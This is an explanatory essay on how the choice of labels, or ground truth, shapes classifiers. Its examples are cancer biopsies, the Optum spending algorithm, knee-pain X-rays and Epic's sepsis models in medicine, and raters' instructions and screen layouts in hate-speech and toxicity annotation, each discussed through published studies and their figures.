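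In a Miami Herald opinion article, *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment* (2020), Adamson and Welch describe how a classifier could make overdiagnosis worse. If software finds subtler abnormalities, more people will have biopsies. Pathologists will then have to judge subtler irregularities and will call some of them cancer. The software will score well on its own test because the test counts every such finding as a success.

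Where the line between "cancer" and "not cancer" should go depends partly on how bad each mistake is. Suppose that leaving a dangerous lesion in place is r times as bad as removing a harmless one. If a lesion has probability p of being dangerous, the expected harm is rp for leaving it and 1 − p for removing it. Removal is the better choice when

p > 1/(1 + r)

The line falls at 10% if r is 9 and at 50% if r is 1. Choosing r means weighing surgery, fear and cost against untreated cancer, a judgement that can't be made with a microscope. Any yes-or-no label includes such a judgement, even if nobody made it deliberately. For instance, if the share of votes is read as a probability, a majority vote sets r at 1, which seems hard to defend for melanoma. In Elmore and colleagues' study, specialists tied on 12 slides, and the researchers recorded the more severe diagnosis. That rule is reasonable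 for anyone who fears missed cancers more than needless operations, but a poor one for anyone with the opposite worry.

Doctors also debate whether to change what counts as cancer. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* reviews the evidence on ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), a growth of abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts of the breast. If the profession stopped calling low-risk DCIS cancer, a classifier trained on the old labels would immediately start producing false alarms, even though the cells would be the same.

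Adamson and Welch propose a third category. A diverse panel would read every biopsy used in training and label it "cancer" or "not cancer" only if all the members agreed, and "disagreement" otherwise. Doctors could then consider gentler treatment for the middle group. This would keep information that is lost in a majority vote, but the middle group tends to grow with the size of the panel, because each added pathologist might disagree with the rest. In the German study, the middle group would have held 46.5% of the lesions, though the eight pathologists had four diagnoses to choose from, which left more room for disagreement.

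Even when eight pathologists agree that a lesion is a melanoma, it may be one that would never have spread. Adamson and Welch think disagreement among pathologists is a hopeful sign for the patient. This is plausible but hard to check, because surgeons have usually removed such lesions before anyone could see how they would develop.

### The lesions nobody biopsied

Doctors also influence biopsy labels by choosing which lesions to biopsy, which causes a distortion called verification bias. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 lesions and its doctors biopsy the 200 that worry them. A classifier then processes all 1,000. Nobody at the clinic would know the facts in the second row of the table.

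| | Malignant | Of these, flagged | Benign | Of these, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 biopsied lesions | 60 | 54 | 140 | 56 |
| 800 other lesions | 16 | 4 | 784 | 40 |

The classifier finds 54 of 60 cancers (90%) among the biopsied lesions, but 58 of 76 (76%) across the whole clinic. Testing only on biopsied lesions also overstates the false alarm rate, because the classifier flags 40% of the benign lesions that doctors biopsied but only 10% of all benign lesions. In that test, a flagged lesion appears to have a 49% chance of being cancer, when the real figure is 38%.

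The clinic could fill the gap by recording the other 800 lesions as benign. Developers often do something similar. Hekler and colleagues note that training sets commonly include lesions labeled only by dermatologists' consensus or because they didn't change between visits. The 16 missed cancers would then count as benign. The classifier's apparent success rate would still be 90%, and the four cancers that it caught and the doctors missed would count as errors. A classifier trained on these labels would learn to overlook whatever the doctors overlook. Even if the labels were described as biopsy results, a lesion would be labeled malignant only when a doctor was worried about it and a pathologist agreed.

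Cortes, Hrabak and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, reviewed 49 studies of tests for thyroid nodules whose needle samples were inconclusive. They rated 31 of the studies at high risk of bias, chiefly because only nodules that surgeons had removed got a definite diagnosis. Nodules with inconclusive samples are malignant in 20% to 30% of cases, but in the two studies that combined AI with molecular tests, about 85% were malignant.

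The bias doesn't make every test look better. Cortes and colleagues point out that some molecular tests meant to rule out cancer may look less reliable than they are, because the harmless nodules they correctly cleared never reached surgery and so aren't counted. Following patients over time provides some of the missing data. One group left nodules in place after a reassuring molecular result, watched them for a median of 34 months, and found one cancer, a rate of 0.6%.

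Studies of appendicitis in children also differ in the evidence they accept for the diagnosis. In *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores, Machine Learning*, Bašković and Pogorelić (2026) report that some studies use a pathologist's examination of the removed appendix, some use what the surgeon saw, and some use the hospital's discharge code. Two models' scores may therefore differ only because their studies defined appendicitis differently.

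One model in the review was built from the records of 551 children who had all had the operation. Its developers set it to miss almost nobody, and it caught 99.7% of appendicitis cases but correctly identified only 17% of the children without the disease. Its data included no children whom surgeons had examined and sent home, and doctors would most want help with the uncertain cases in that group. Another model, also built largely on children who had surgery, scored 0.996 on a scale where 1 means it always ranks a sick child above a healthy one. Bašković and Pogorelić treat such a high score as a warning sign. A British and Irish study did better by using the pathologist's report for children who had surgery and structured follow-up for the rest. Even then, the label means something slightly different in the two groups, because a mild appendicitis that clears up by itself would presumably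 count as disease in a child who had the operation and as health in one who didn't.

### Testing against uncertain labels

For many conditions, there is no biopsy to confirm the diagnosis. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) instead uses dermatologists' diagnoses of photographs that patients took themselves. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (2021), a comment in The Lancet Digital Health, argues that developers should report agreement rather than accuracy when they use anything less than the reference standard. This is medicine's term for the best available method of establishing whether a condition is present, and "opinion and practice" in the profession determine what qualifies.

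It can be hard to keep a model's accuracy against biopsies separate from its agreement with doctors. In *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Differentiating Ocular Surface Squamous Neoplasia*, De Luca, Menna and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on 90 eye lesions and aimed to report the two separately, using three specialists to measure agreement. They report an accuracy of 78.9% and, for agreement, a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But the kappa calculated from their biopsy counts is also 0.58, so the paper may have mislabeled one comparison as the other.

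Another response is to include the experts' uncertainty in the test. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, worked with skin conditions for which each dermatologist had listed several possible diagnoses. Ordinary evaluation reduces these lists to one correct answer per case. Stutz and colleagues instead use the lists to estimate how probable each condition is and how far off that estimate could be. They draw many sets of probabilities that fit the lists, score the classifier against each set, and average the results. In a simplified case where the lists favour eczema over psoriasis by 60 to 40, a classifier that answers "eczema" scores 1 in an ordinary test but 0.6 in this one.

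The correct label was seriously uncertain for a large portion of the dermatology cases. Ordinary evaluation severely overestimated performance, and the uncertainty could move a score by several percentage points. The method still relies on dermatologists' opinions, so it can't correct a mistake they all share.

Elangovan and colleagues explain why uncertain labels also make it hard to tell a good reader from a poor one. If the correct answer is the one most experts gave, and 60% gave it, another expert of the same kind will match it about 60% of the time. Someone tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question will match it 50% of the time, only about 10 percentage points less often. The gap grows to about 40 points on cases where 90% of experts agree.

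Elangovan and colleagues checked this on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled, using three other radiologists as the experts under test. The three agreed with the majority label 95% of the time when the five had been unanimous and 63% of the time when the five had split three to two, close to the predicted 60%. The radiologists under test scored 0.98 out of 1 at spotting support devices such as tubes and wires on the unanimous X-rays, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 trailed by more than 0.22. On the split X-rays, the radiologists fell to 0.72 and the AI models scored slightly higher, at about 0.76. A single overall score would blend these results and obscure the AI models' weakness on the unanimous X-rays, so Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by how far the experts agreed. Their analysis assumes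 that the majority defines the right answer, however, so it doesn't cover cases where most experts are wrong.

Biopsy labels let researchers look for such cases. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained 25 networks on a large public collection of skin images and found 823 images that every network got wrong. Random errors would have produced about three such images at most. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then judged 190 of these difficult images and 80 easy ones that every network had got right. Their diagnoses matched the label for 66.2% of the easy images and 29.6% of the difficult ones. They also agreed less with one another on the difficult images.

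Cino and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are to blame, because biopsies had confirmed 245 of the 254 difficult images whose labels they could trace. Elmore and colleagues' results weaken that argument, since another pathologist may well have read the slides behind some of the 823 images differently. Poor image quality explains part of the problem. Some of the images also probably don't show what the pathologist saw in the tissue, and a network can't learn to detect what isn't in its input, however good the label. Cino and colleagues suggest comparing software with doctors on patients examined in person, where a dermatologist can feel the lesion as well as look at it.

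## What happens when the label records spending, treatment or a doctor's grade?

A biopsy label comes from someone examining the tissue. Many medical labels are less direct evidence of disease, because developers take them from records that hospitals keep for other purposes, such as bills, drug orders and radiologists' grades of X-rays. These records are plentiful and inexpensive to collect, but they describe what a health system did about an illness. A model trained to reproduce these labels therefore learns the health system's practices along with the disease.

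### Spending in place of illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex needs, and use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one that affected millions of patients. It scored patients by predicting how much their care would cost. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the health system that supplied the data automatically marked patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th.

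Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* describes an algorithm that used cost as its label. Among patients it classed as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with similar scores. Researchers found this gap by comparing the scores with the medical histories of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Cost had seemed to be a good proxy for health by some measures of predictive accuracy, and sicker people generally cost more. It is also convenient to use because it comes in a single unit and hospitals already record it.

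Obermeyer and colleagues trace the gap to unequal access to care, which leads the health system to spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. If spending rose in proportion to the number of illnesses, a 26.3% gap would mean that the system spent about 79 cents per illness on Black patients for every dollar it spent per illness on white patients. This is only a rough guide because the mix of care also differed, and Black patients' costs included more emergency visits for complications of diabetes and high blood pressure.

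Black patients made up 17.7% of the people who received extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues estimate that removing the disparity would have raised that share to 46.5%.

The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in its own national data on more than 3.5 million patients. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the two groups then tried a label that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. Healthcare Dive gives the reduction as 84%. On either figure, most of the disparity came from the choice of what to predict.

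Optum, the company behind the algorithm, called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems use much more than cost to select patients, as Morse reports in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. That may be a fair point about patients who were only referred on the basis of their score, but it is a weaker defence for those above the 97th percentile, who were picked out automatically.

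The label was suitable for predicting costs for an insurer's budget, but it was a mistake to use it to decide who most needed help. There is also more than one way to define "need". A programme could serve the sickest patients, the most expensive ones, or the ones whose health it would improve most. Counting chronic conditions favours the sickest, but it treats mild asthma and heart failure as equal unless somebody decides how to weight them.

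### A doctor's grade or a patient's pain

Two of the same researchers later helped study knee osteoarthritis, in which the joint gradually wears away. Radiologists usually grade its severity from an X-ray on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which was developed decades ago through research on white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for instance from stress or social isolation, or from a problem in the knee that the grade doesn't reflect. The cause matters for treatment because surgery can only help with a problem in the knee.

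To separate them, the team trained a network on 25,049 X-rays, using each patient's own pain score for that knee as the label. They tested it on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 other patients. The average gap in pain scores between Black patients and the rest was 10.6 points. The team then compared patients whose knees were rated equally severe, first by the radiologists' grade and then by the network's score.

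| Severity held equal by | Remaining racial gap in pain | Share of the gap accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.6 points | – |
| Radiologist's grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Network's score | 6.1 points | 43% |

The network's score also accounted for 32% of the gap between lower-income patients and the rest, compared with 16% for the grade, and 30% of the gap by education, compared with 8% for the grade.

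Pain is a subjective label, but it could reveal more about a knee than a specialist's grade because the network's only input was the X-ray, so pain from stress that leaves no trace on the image mostly averages out. However, an X-ray might contain clues to a patient's race, which the network could use to guess at pain. The team checked and found that the score still predicted pain among patients of the same race, and did so better than the grade.

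The result depended on which patients were in the training data as well as on the label. When the researchers removed all Black patients, the network's score accounted for only 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for equally large but diverse training sets.

The comparison somewhat favours the network, because the team trained it to predict pain and then judged it partly on pain, whereas radiologists grade visible damage. In the German skin cancer experiment, each network also did better on the kind of label it was trained on. But the network's score and the radiologists' grade came from the same X-rays, so the result shows that the images contain information about pain that the grade leaves out. Nobody knows which features the network used. Both measures predict an individual's pain poorly, with the network's score explaining 16% of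 the variation and the grade 10%. More than half of the racial gap remains unexplained.

The team also simulated how the new score would change eligibility for knee replacement. They counted a knee as potentially eligible if it had both severe pain and severe osteoarthritis. Among Black patients' knees, 11% qualified when severity was measured by the radiologists' grade, and 22% qualified when it was measured by the network's score, with the same total number of knees classed as severe. The researchers call this analysis speculative because they had no data on how surgeons decided or on whether the newly eligible patients would have benefited. But they also knew of no trial showing that the benefit of surgery depends on how the X-ray looks, so the case for relying on the grade is unproven too.

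A developer who trains on pain scores instead of a radiologist's grades treats the patient as the authority on how bad a knee is. People have knee replacements largely to relieve pain, so pain scores seem the better label for deciding who might need one. The radiologist's grades would probably be better for studying how cartilage wears down.

### When does sepsis begin?

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. One in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, and early treatment saves lives. But doctors often can't be sure a patient has sepsis until afterwards, so anyone who trains a model to predict it has to decide who had it and when it began.

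The hospital records company Epic Systems released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of American hospitals adopted. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who later helped evaluate the model, explains that Epic took cases hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. In effect, Singh says, the model predicted "sepsis that was recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians". Clinicians miss some cases, and hospitals differ in what they bill as sepsis.

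In 2021 Singh's team published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, using a definition of sepsis closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the team found 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

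Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold and left out the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic also pointed to 183 patients, 7% of those with sepsis, whom the model would probably have caught and doctors might otherwise have missed. The threshold affects the number of alerts, but it can't explain an AUROC of 0.63, which doesn't depend on the threshold. The difference in labels is a more likely explanation. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two sides "differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis".

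Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at the timing in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 stays at the same medical centre. In 3,766 of these stays, the patient had sepsis by a definition that combined the CDC's and Medicare's criteria. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis) before the patient met the criteria. An alert could therefore count as an early success even if a doctor was already treating the patient. Kamran and colleagues recalculated the results twice, once using only the scores from before the patient met the criteria and once using only those from before the first of these orders.

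| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors acted, then, the model was no better than chance. It used antibiotic orders as an input, so much of its apparent predictive ability probably came from doctors' own suspicions. Part of the decline, though, occurred because less information is available early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that didn't use doctors' orders, and its AUROC fell by 0.09 between the same two points, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a drop of 0.15 for Epic's model.

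In 2022 Epic released a second model, which hospitals can train on their own records. Its label is Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires organ dysfunction around the time of a suspected infection. This improves on billing codes but still depends on what doctors do. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) counted an infection as suspected only if doctors had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. They acknowledge that this excludes patients whose sepsis nobody treated.

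The onset time may also be too late to be useful. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, showed 153 clinicians descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, the clinicians chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. A model that predicted the onset exactly would prompt treatment hours later than these clinicians wanted. However, the survey covered only eight cases, and because all of them were sepsis, it can't show how often the same clinicians would have given antibiotics to patients who didn't need them.

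The second model performs better. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits and stays across four health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. The range fell only slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90, when they used scores from before doctors showed any sign of recognising sepsis. The model was already sending alerts at all four systems, so an alert might have led a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that then made the patient count as a sepsis case. But recorded sepsis rates stayed about the same after the health systems began using the model, so this probably didn't happen often.

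Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. They trained the second model on records from a Massachusetts health system, with Sepsis-3 as the label, and ran it on 198,494 later encounters. They then graded its predictions against Sepsis-3, SEP-1 and the Adult Sepsis Event. SEP-1 is the basis for federal reporting on hospital quality, and the CDC designed the Adult Sepsis Event for public health surveillance. Average precision in the table is roughly the share of alerts that are correct, averaged over all possible thresholds.

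| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Average precision | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 0.24 | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 1.4 hours |

The patients and the model were the same in every row, yet one definition yields almost two and a half times as many cases as another, and the warning time ranges from 1.4 to 4.5 hours. Dutta and colleagues conclude that the model performed best on Sepsis-3, the definition used in training. Its precision was highest on Sepsis-3, but its AUROC was higher on SEP-1. Precision also tends to be lower when a condition is rarer. Random guessing would have an average precision equal to the share of encounters with sepsis, and the model's average precision is about 8 times that level for Sepsis-3, 13 times for SEP-1 and 6 times for the Adult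 Sepsis Event. A vendor and a critic could both report accurate figures for this model and still give very different impressions of it by choosing different definitions or metrics.

The results before treatment are less clear than the paper suggests. Dutta and colleagues report no significant decline in performance when they excluded scores from after doctors recognised sepsis, and their figures for cultures and antibiotics mostly support this. But when they used only scores from before the first lactate test, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

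Epic has not addressed this study in its published comments, but it did respond to a 2026 meta-analysis that found an average AUROC of 0.65 for its sepsis model. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, a spokesperson says that most of the pooled studies tested first-generation models, and that researchers have independently validated the current one at four health systems. This is a reasonable answer to complaints about the older model, but the validation used Sepsis-3, the same definition as the training label, so it doesn't show how the model would perform under a different definition.

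Sepsis-3 defines infection broadly, while the Adult Sepsis Event requires a sustained course of antibiotics, which excludes many patients treated briefly as a precaution. A hospital might choose Sepsis-3 if it worries most about missing an infection, or the Adult Sepsis Event if it worries about unnecessary antibiotics.

### What would have happened otherwise

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, list five ways in which a recorded outcome can differ systematically from the one that decision-makers care about:

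- Outcome measurement error occurs when the label is a poor measure of the construct, as spending was of illness.
- Intervention effects arise because past decisions changed the outcome. Early antibiotics, for instance, may stop an infection from ever meeting the criteria for sepsis.
- Selective labels are outcomes that become visible only after certain decisions. A court can find out whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if a judge grants bail.
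- Selection bias arises when people's characteristics influenced those decisions, so that some groups are over- or under-represented among the recorded outcomes.
- Confounding occurs when something missing from the records influenced both the decision and the outcome. A doctor may treat a patient sooner because the patient looks frail, and frail patients are also more likely to die.

Measurement error can affect any label. The other four problems arise only when the decision can change the outcome, which is usually why people want a prediction. Researchers often ignore all five. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on how people make decisions with a model's help. In 66 of them, the researchers assumed that the label was the same as the real target, that the person and the model had the same information, and that decisions did not affect outcomes.

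Guerdan and colleagues recommend finding such problems with a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, which involves imagining a model that predicts the label perfectly and asking what concerns remain. A model that predicted spending perfectly would still miss Black patients who are sicker than their costs suggest. One that reproduced the radiologists' grades perfectly would still leave 91% of the racial gap in knee pain unexplained. A perfect model of Epic's first label would identify the moment when a clinician was going to act anyway.

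*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) argues that a label can mislead even when every record is correct. In the 1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at greatest risk. One model learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. This was true in the data because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and often sent these patients straight to intensive care.

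Suppose that, with ordinary care, pneumonia would kill 15% of patients with asthma and 10% of other patients, but that asthma patients receive intensive care, which lowers their death rate to 5%. The records would then show a death rate of 5% for asthma patients and 10% for the rest. A model trained on these records would rank asthma patients as the safer group, and a hospital that followed it would send home the patients who most needed to be admitted. The deaths would be recorded correctly, but under unequal care, while the doctors wanted to know each group's risk if all patients received the same care.

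Tal calls this mismatch target specification bias and thinks it is widespread, because people who choose treatments usually want to know what difference a treatment would make. The argument applies to diagnosis too. Black patients in the United States tend to have skin cancer diagnosed at a later stage, so even reliable biopsies don't show what doctors would have found if every patient had been examined equally early. Spending has a similar problem, since the relevant figure might be what a patient's care would cost if everyone had equal access.

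Some people, such as a manager planning how many intensive care beds to staff, instead need to predict what will happen under the hospital's usual practice, including its special treatment of asthma patients. "The same care" could also mean several things. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that an organisation deciding whom to help should predict each person's risk without the help, while one deciding whom to give an opportunity, such as a loan or bail, should predict the risk if the person gets it. Even then, the patient at greatest risk without treatment may not be the one whom treatment would help most, so a hospital with one free bed still has to decide whether risk or benefit matters more.

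Better records can't supply the missing outcomes, because each patient receives only one course of treatment. Researchers can sometimes estimate those outcomes by comparing similar patients whom doctors treated differently, but this works only if the records include everything that influenced both the doctors' decisions and the outcomes. A randomised trial would avoid that assumption, but in the pneumonia case it would mean sending randomly chosen asthma patients home.

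## How do instructions to raters change a classifier?

Developers usually pay people to label which online posts are hateful or break a rule, because there are no existing records of this as there are in hospitals. The question developers ask these raters then becomes a large part of the definition of ground truth.

### A rater's own view or a written rule

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways of instructing raters. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own views and the developers keep the differences between them. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply a rule someone else wrote, and the developers treat disagreement as a sign that a rater made a mistake or the rule was unclear.

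The researchers randomly divided 60 raters into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

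Raters given the short definition disagreed as much as raters giving their own opinions, and on much the same posts. A dataset can therefore have an official definition of hate speech even though its labels reflect raters' personal opinions. The detailed guidelines did get raters to apply the same standard, but that standard was not necessarily a good one.

Descriptive labels can show how opinion varies or help estimate how many users would accept a moderator's decision. They require many raters from the right population, which is expensive. One project collected the views of 641 people but could cover only 15 posts. It is also hard to tell an unusual opinion from a careless mistake. Prescriptive labels suit a platform that has a policy to enforce, and another advantage is that outsiders can read the policy and object to it. But somebody has to choose the policy, and no guidelines cover every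 post, so raters still have to use their own judgement in some cases. Röttger and colleagues are most critical of datasets whose makers never chose between descriptive and prescriptive labelling, because the labels are neither a proper measure of opinion nor based on a single standard.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters in prescriptive labelling seldom record which guideline led them to a label, and proposes that they should. Without that record, a developer who later changes one guideline can't tell which labels to revisit.

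### Is the feature present, or did someone break the rule?

A developer who distrusts raters' opinions might ask them only about facts. Suppose a school bans meals that are high in sugar, contain a lot of fried food, or lack a full serving of fruit and vegetables. Raters could say which of these features a meal has, and a computer could then mark the meal as a violation if it has any. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested in *Judging facts, judging norms* whether this gives the same answers as asking people directly whether the meal breaks the rule.

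The researchers wrote four rules of this kind: the school meal policy, a dress code, a pet code for dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for forum comments. Each rule had three features, and for each rule they collected 2,000 photographs or comments. Twenty people judged each item's features without seeing the rule. Another 20 read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked which features were present.

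Raters who knew they were judging violations found fewer of them than raters who judged features. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant for 37.8% of the meals, and for 63.3% of the contentious meals, where at least a fifth of the raters judging features had dissented.

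Part of the gap might come from the computer's rule, since a rater who answers three questions has three chances to produce a violation. But the rule can't explain the whole gap, because raters who knew the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often. The gap also remained when the researchers told the raters judging features about the setting, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school. Asking about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference, and asking for the features before the verdict didn't either.

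Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone. As with the decision to remove a lesion, how sure a rater must be depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A rater who is 60% sure that a skirt counts as short might call it short when describing it, but not call it a violation if a false accusation seems twice as bad as a missed violation.

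The evidence is weakest for comments, the setting closest to content moderation. Only 3.5% of comments showed a significant difference, and such a test can flag up to 5% of items by chance. The shift in the average across all 2,000 comments is better supported. The researchers also picked items that arguably had at least one of the features, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary traffic.

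The difference carried over to trained models. When Balagopalan and colleagues tested models against people's direct judgements of violation, those trained on feature labels were less accurate and found too many violations under all four rules. Training on feature labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20% to 40% label noise or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. On comments, training a small language model on direct judgements instead of feature labels improved its accuracy by 5.5%, while replacing it with a larger model trained on feature labels gained only 2.1%. Results on comments varied a good deal between training runs.

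This test treats direct judgements as the truth, which favours the models trained on them. That is reasonable for a system that will stand in for human moderators, since it should presumably decide as they would. Someone who wants rules applied to the letter could argue that the lenient raters were wrong, because any short skirt breaks a rule that bans short skirts. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether people should settle the facts before reaching a verdict, and observe that juries usually don't report their factual findings first. For software that only tells a moderator what a post contains, feature labels would be better.

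The finding also complicates asking raters to apply a written rule. Balagopalan and colleagues count both of Röttger's approaches as descriptive, because "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" asks people to classify a post, not to judge whether its author is at fault. Developers still build labels from features. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), for example, a benchmark for image classifiers that have to follow changing policies, combines explicit rules with attributes that labellers vote on. This makes each label easy to audit, but the labels may be stricter than those people would give if asked directly about violations.

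### Screens and sample questions

Labels can shift even when the definition stays the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) gave 917 American raters the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language and randomly assigned them to one of five screen layouts. Three raters labelled each of 3,000 tweets under each layout.

| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
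|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

One layout produced a quarter more hate speech labels than another for the same tweets. The single-screen layout produced the fewest labels of either kind. Kern and colleagues suspect that developers use this layout most, because it takes the fewest clicks.

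They then trained a separate language model on the labels from each layout. For offensive language, the predictions of the model trained on single-screen labels agreed with those of the other four at 0.68 to 0.75 (1 is perfect agreement), while the other four agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90. For hate speech, the models agreed with one another more (0.75 to 0.84) than the majority labels from the different layouts did (0.48 to 0.60). With only three raters per tweet, much of the disagreement between layouts was probably due to chance, which training tends to average out.

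Models trained on labels from one layout did no better on test labels from that layout than on labels from the others, unlike the networks in the German skin cancer experiment. Layout seems to shift how readily raters say "yes", which is a smaller change than replacing a biopsy with a doctor's opinion.

Examples in the instructions can have a stronger effect. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 benchmarks with test questions written by crowd workers. On average, 73% of the sample questions in a benchmark's instructions shared one pattern of words, and so did about 61% of the questions that workers then wrote. In one set about the duration of events, all three samples used "how long", as did 88% of the workers' questions. When the researchers removed the samples from the instructions for two benchmarks, the patterns became much less common.

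A model trained only on questions that followed the pattern scored 55.9 on similar questions and 42.2 on the rest. The gap was smaller for a larger model, and it shrank to four points when the training data included both kinds of question. The workers wrote questions rather than labelling posts, so the experiment doesn't directly measure the effect on a toxicity classifier. But it suggests that if all the examples of toxicity in a set of guidelines contain slurs, raters might learn to look for slurs.

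### One comment, three meanings of "toxic"

An imaginary comment in a discussion of vaccines reads, "Only an idiot would take medical advice from a priest. Go back to church and let the adults talk." Twenty raters label it under each of three definitions. The results are invented but plausible.

| "Toxic" means | Raters who say "toxic" | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to make someone leave the discussion | 14 of 20 | Toxic |
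| An attack on a protected group | 5 of 20 | Not toxic |
| A breach of the forum's rule: "No insults aimed at other users. Harsh criticism of institutions is allowed." | 18 of 20 if they see that it answers a user who quoted a priest, 4 of 20 if they see it alone | Toxic or not toxic, depending on the evidence |

Defining a toxic comment as one that would make people leave a conversation prioritizes keeping them there and makes readers' reactions the standard. A blunt but accurate correction could count as toxic if it drives people away. Raters also have to guess how others would feel, so a rater who finds a comment funny might still label it "toxic".

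Defining toxicity as an attack on a protected group prioritizes equal standing between groups. Somebody has to list the groups and decide whether mocking churchgoers is an attack on a religion. A vicious insult to one person can be labeled non-toxic if it has nothing to do with that person's group.

The forum's rule makes moderation more predictable, because users can read it before they post and appeal to it afterwards. The other values in the rule come from its writer, who chose to protect users from insults but not churches from criticism, though another forum might do the reverse.

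These definitions differ in which comments they rank as worse, not only in strictness, so adjusting a classifier's cut-off can't turn one into another. The calm remark "Members of that faith should not be allowed to teach" might drive away fewer readers than the comment about the priest, but it is much more clearly an attack on a protected group. A classifier trained to predict whether comments drive readers away would rank the vaccine comment as worse, while one trained to detect attacks on protected groups would rank the calm remark as worse.

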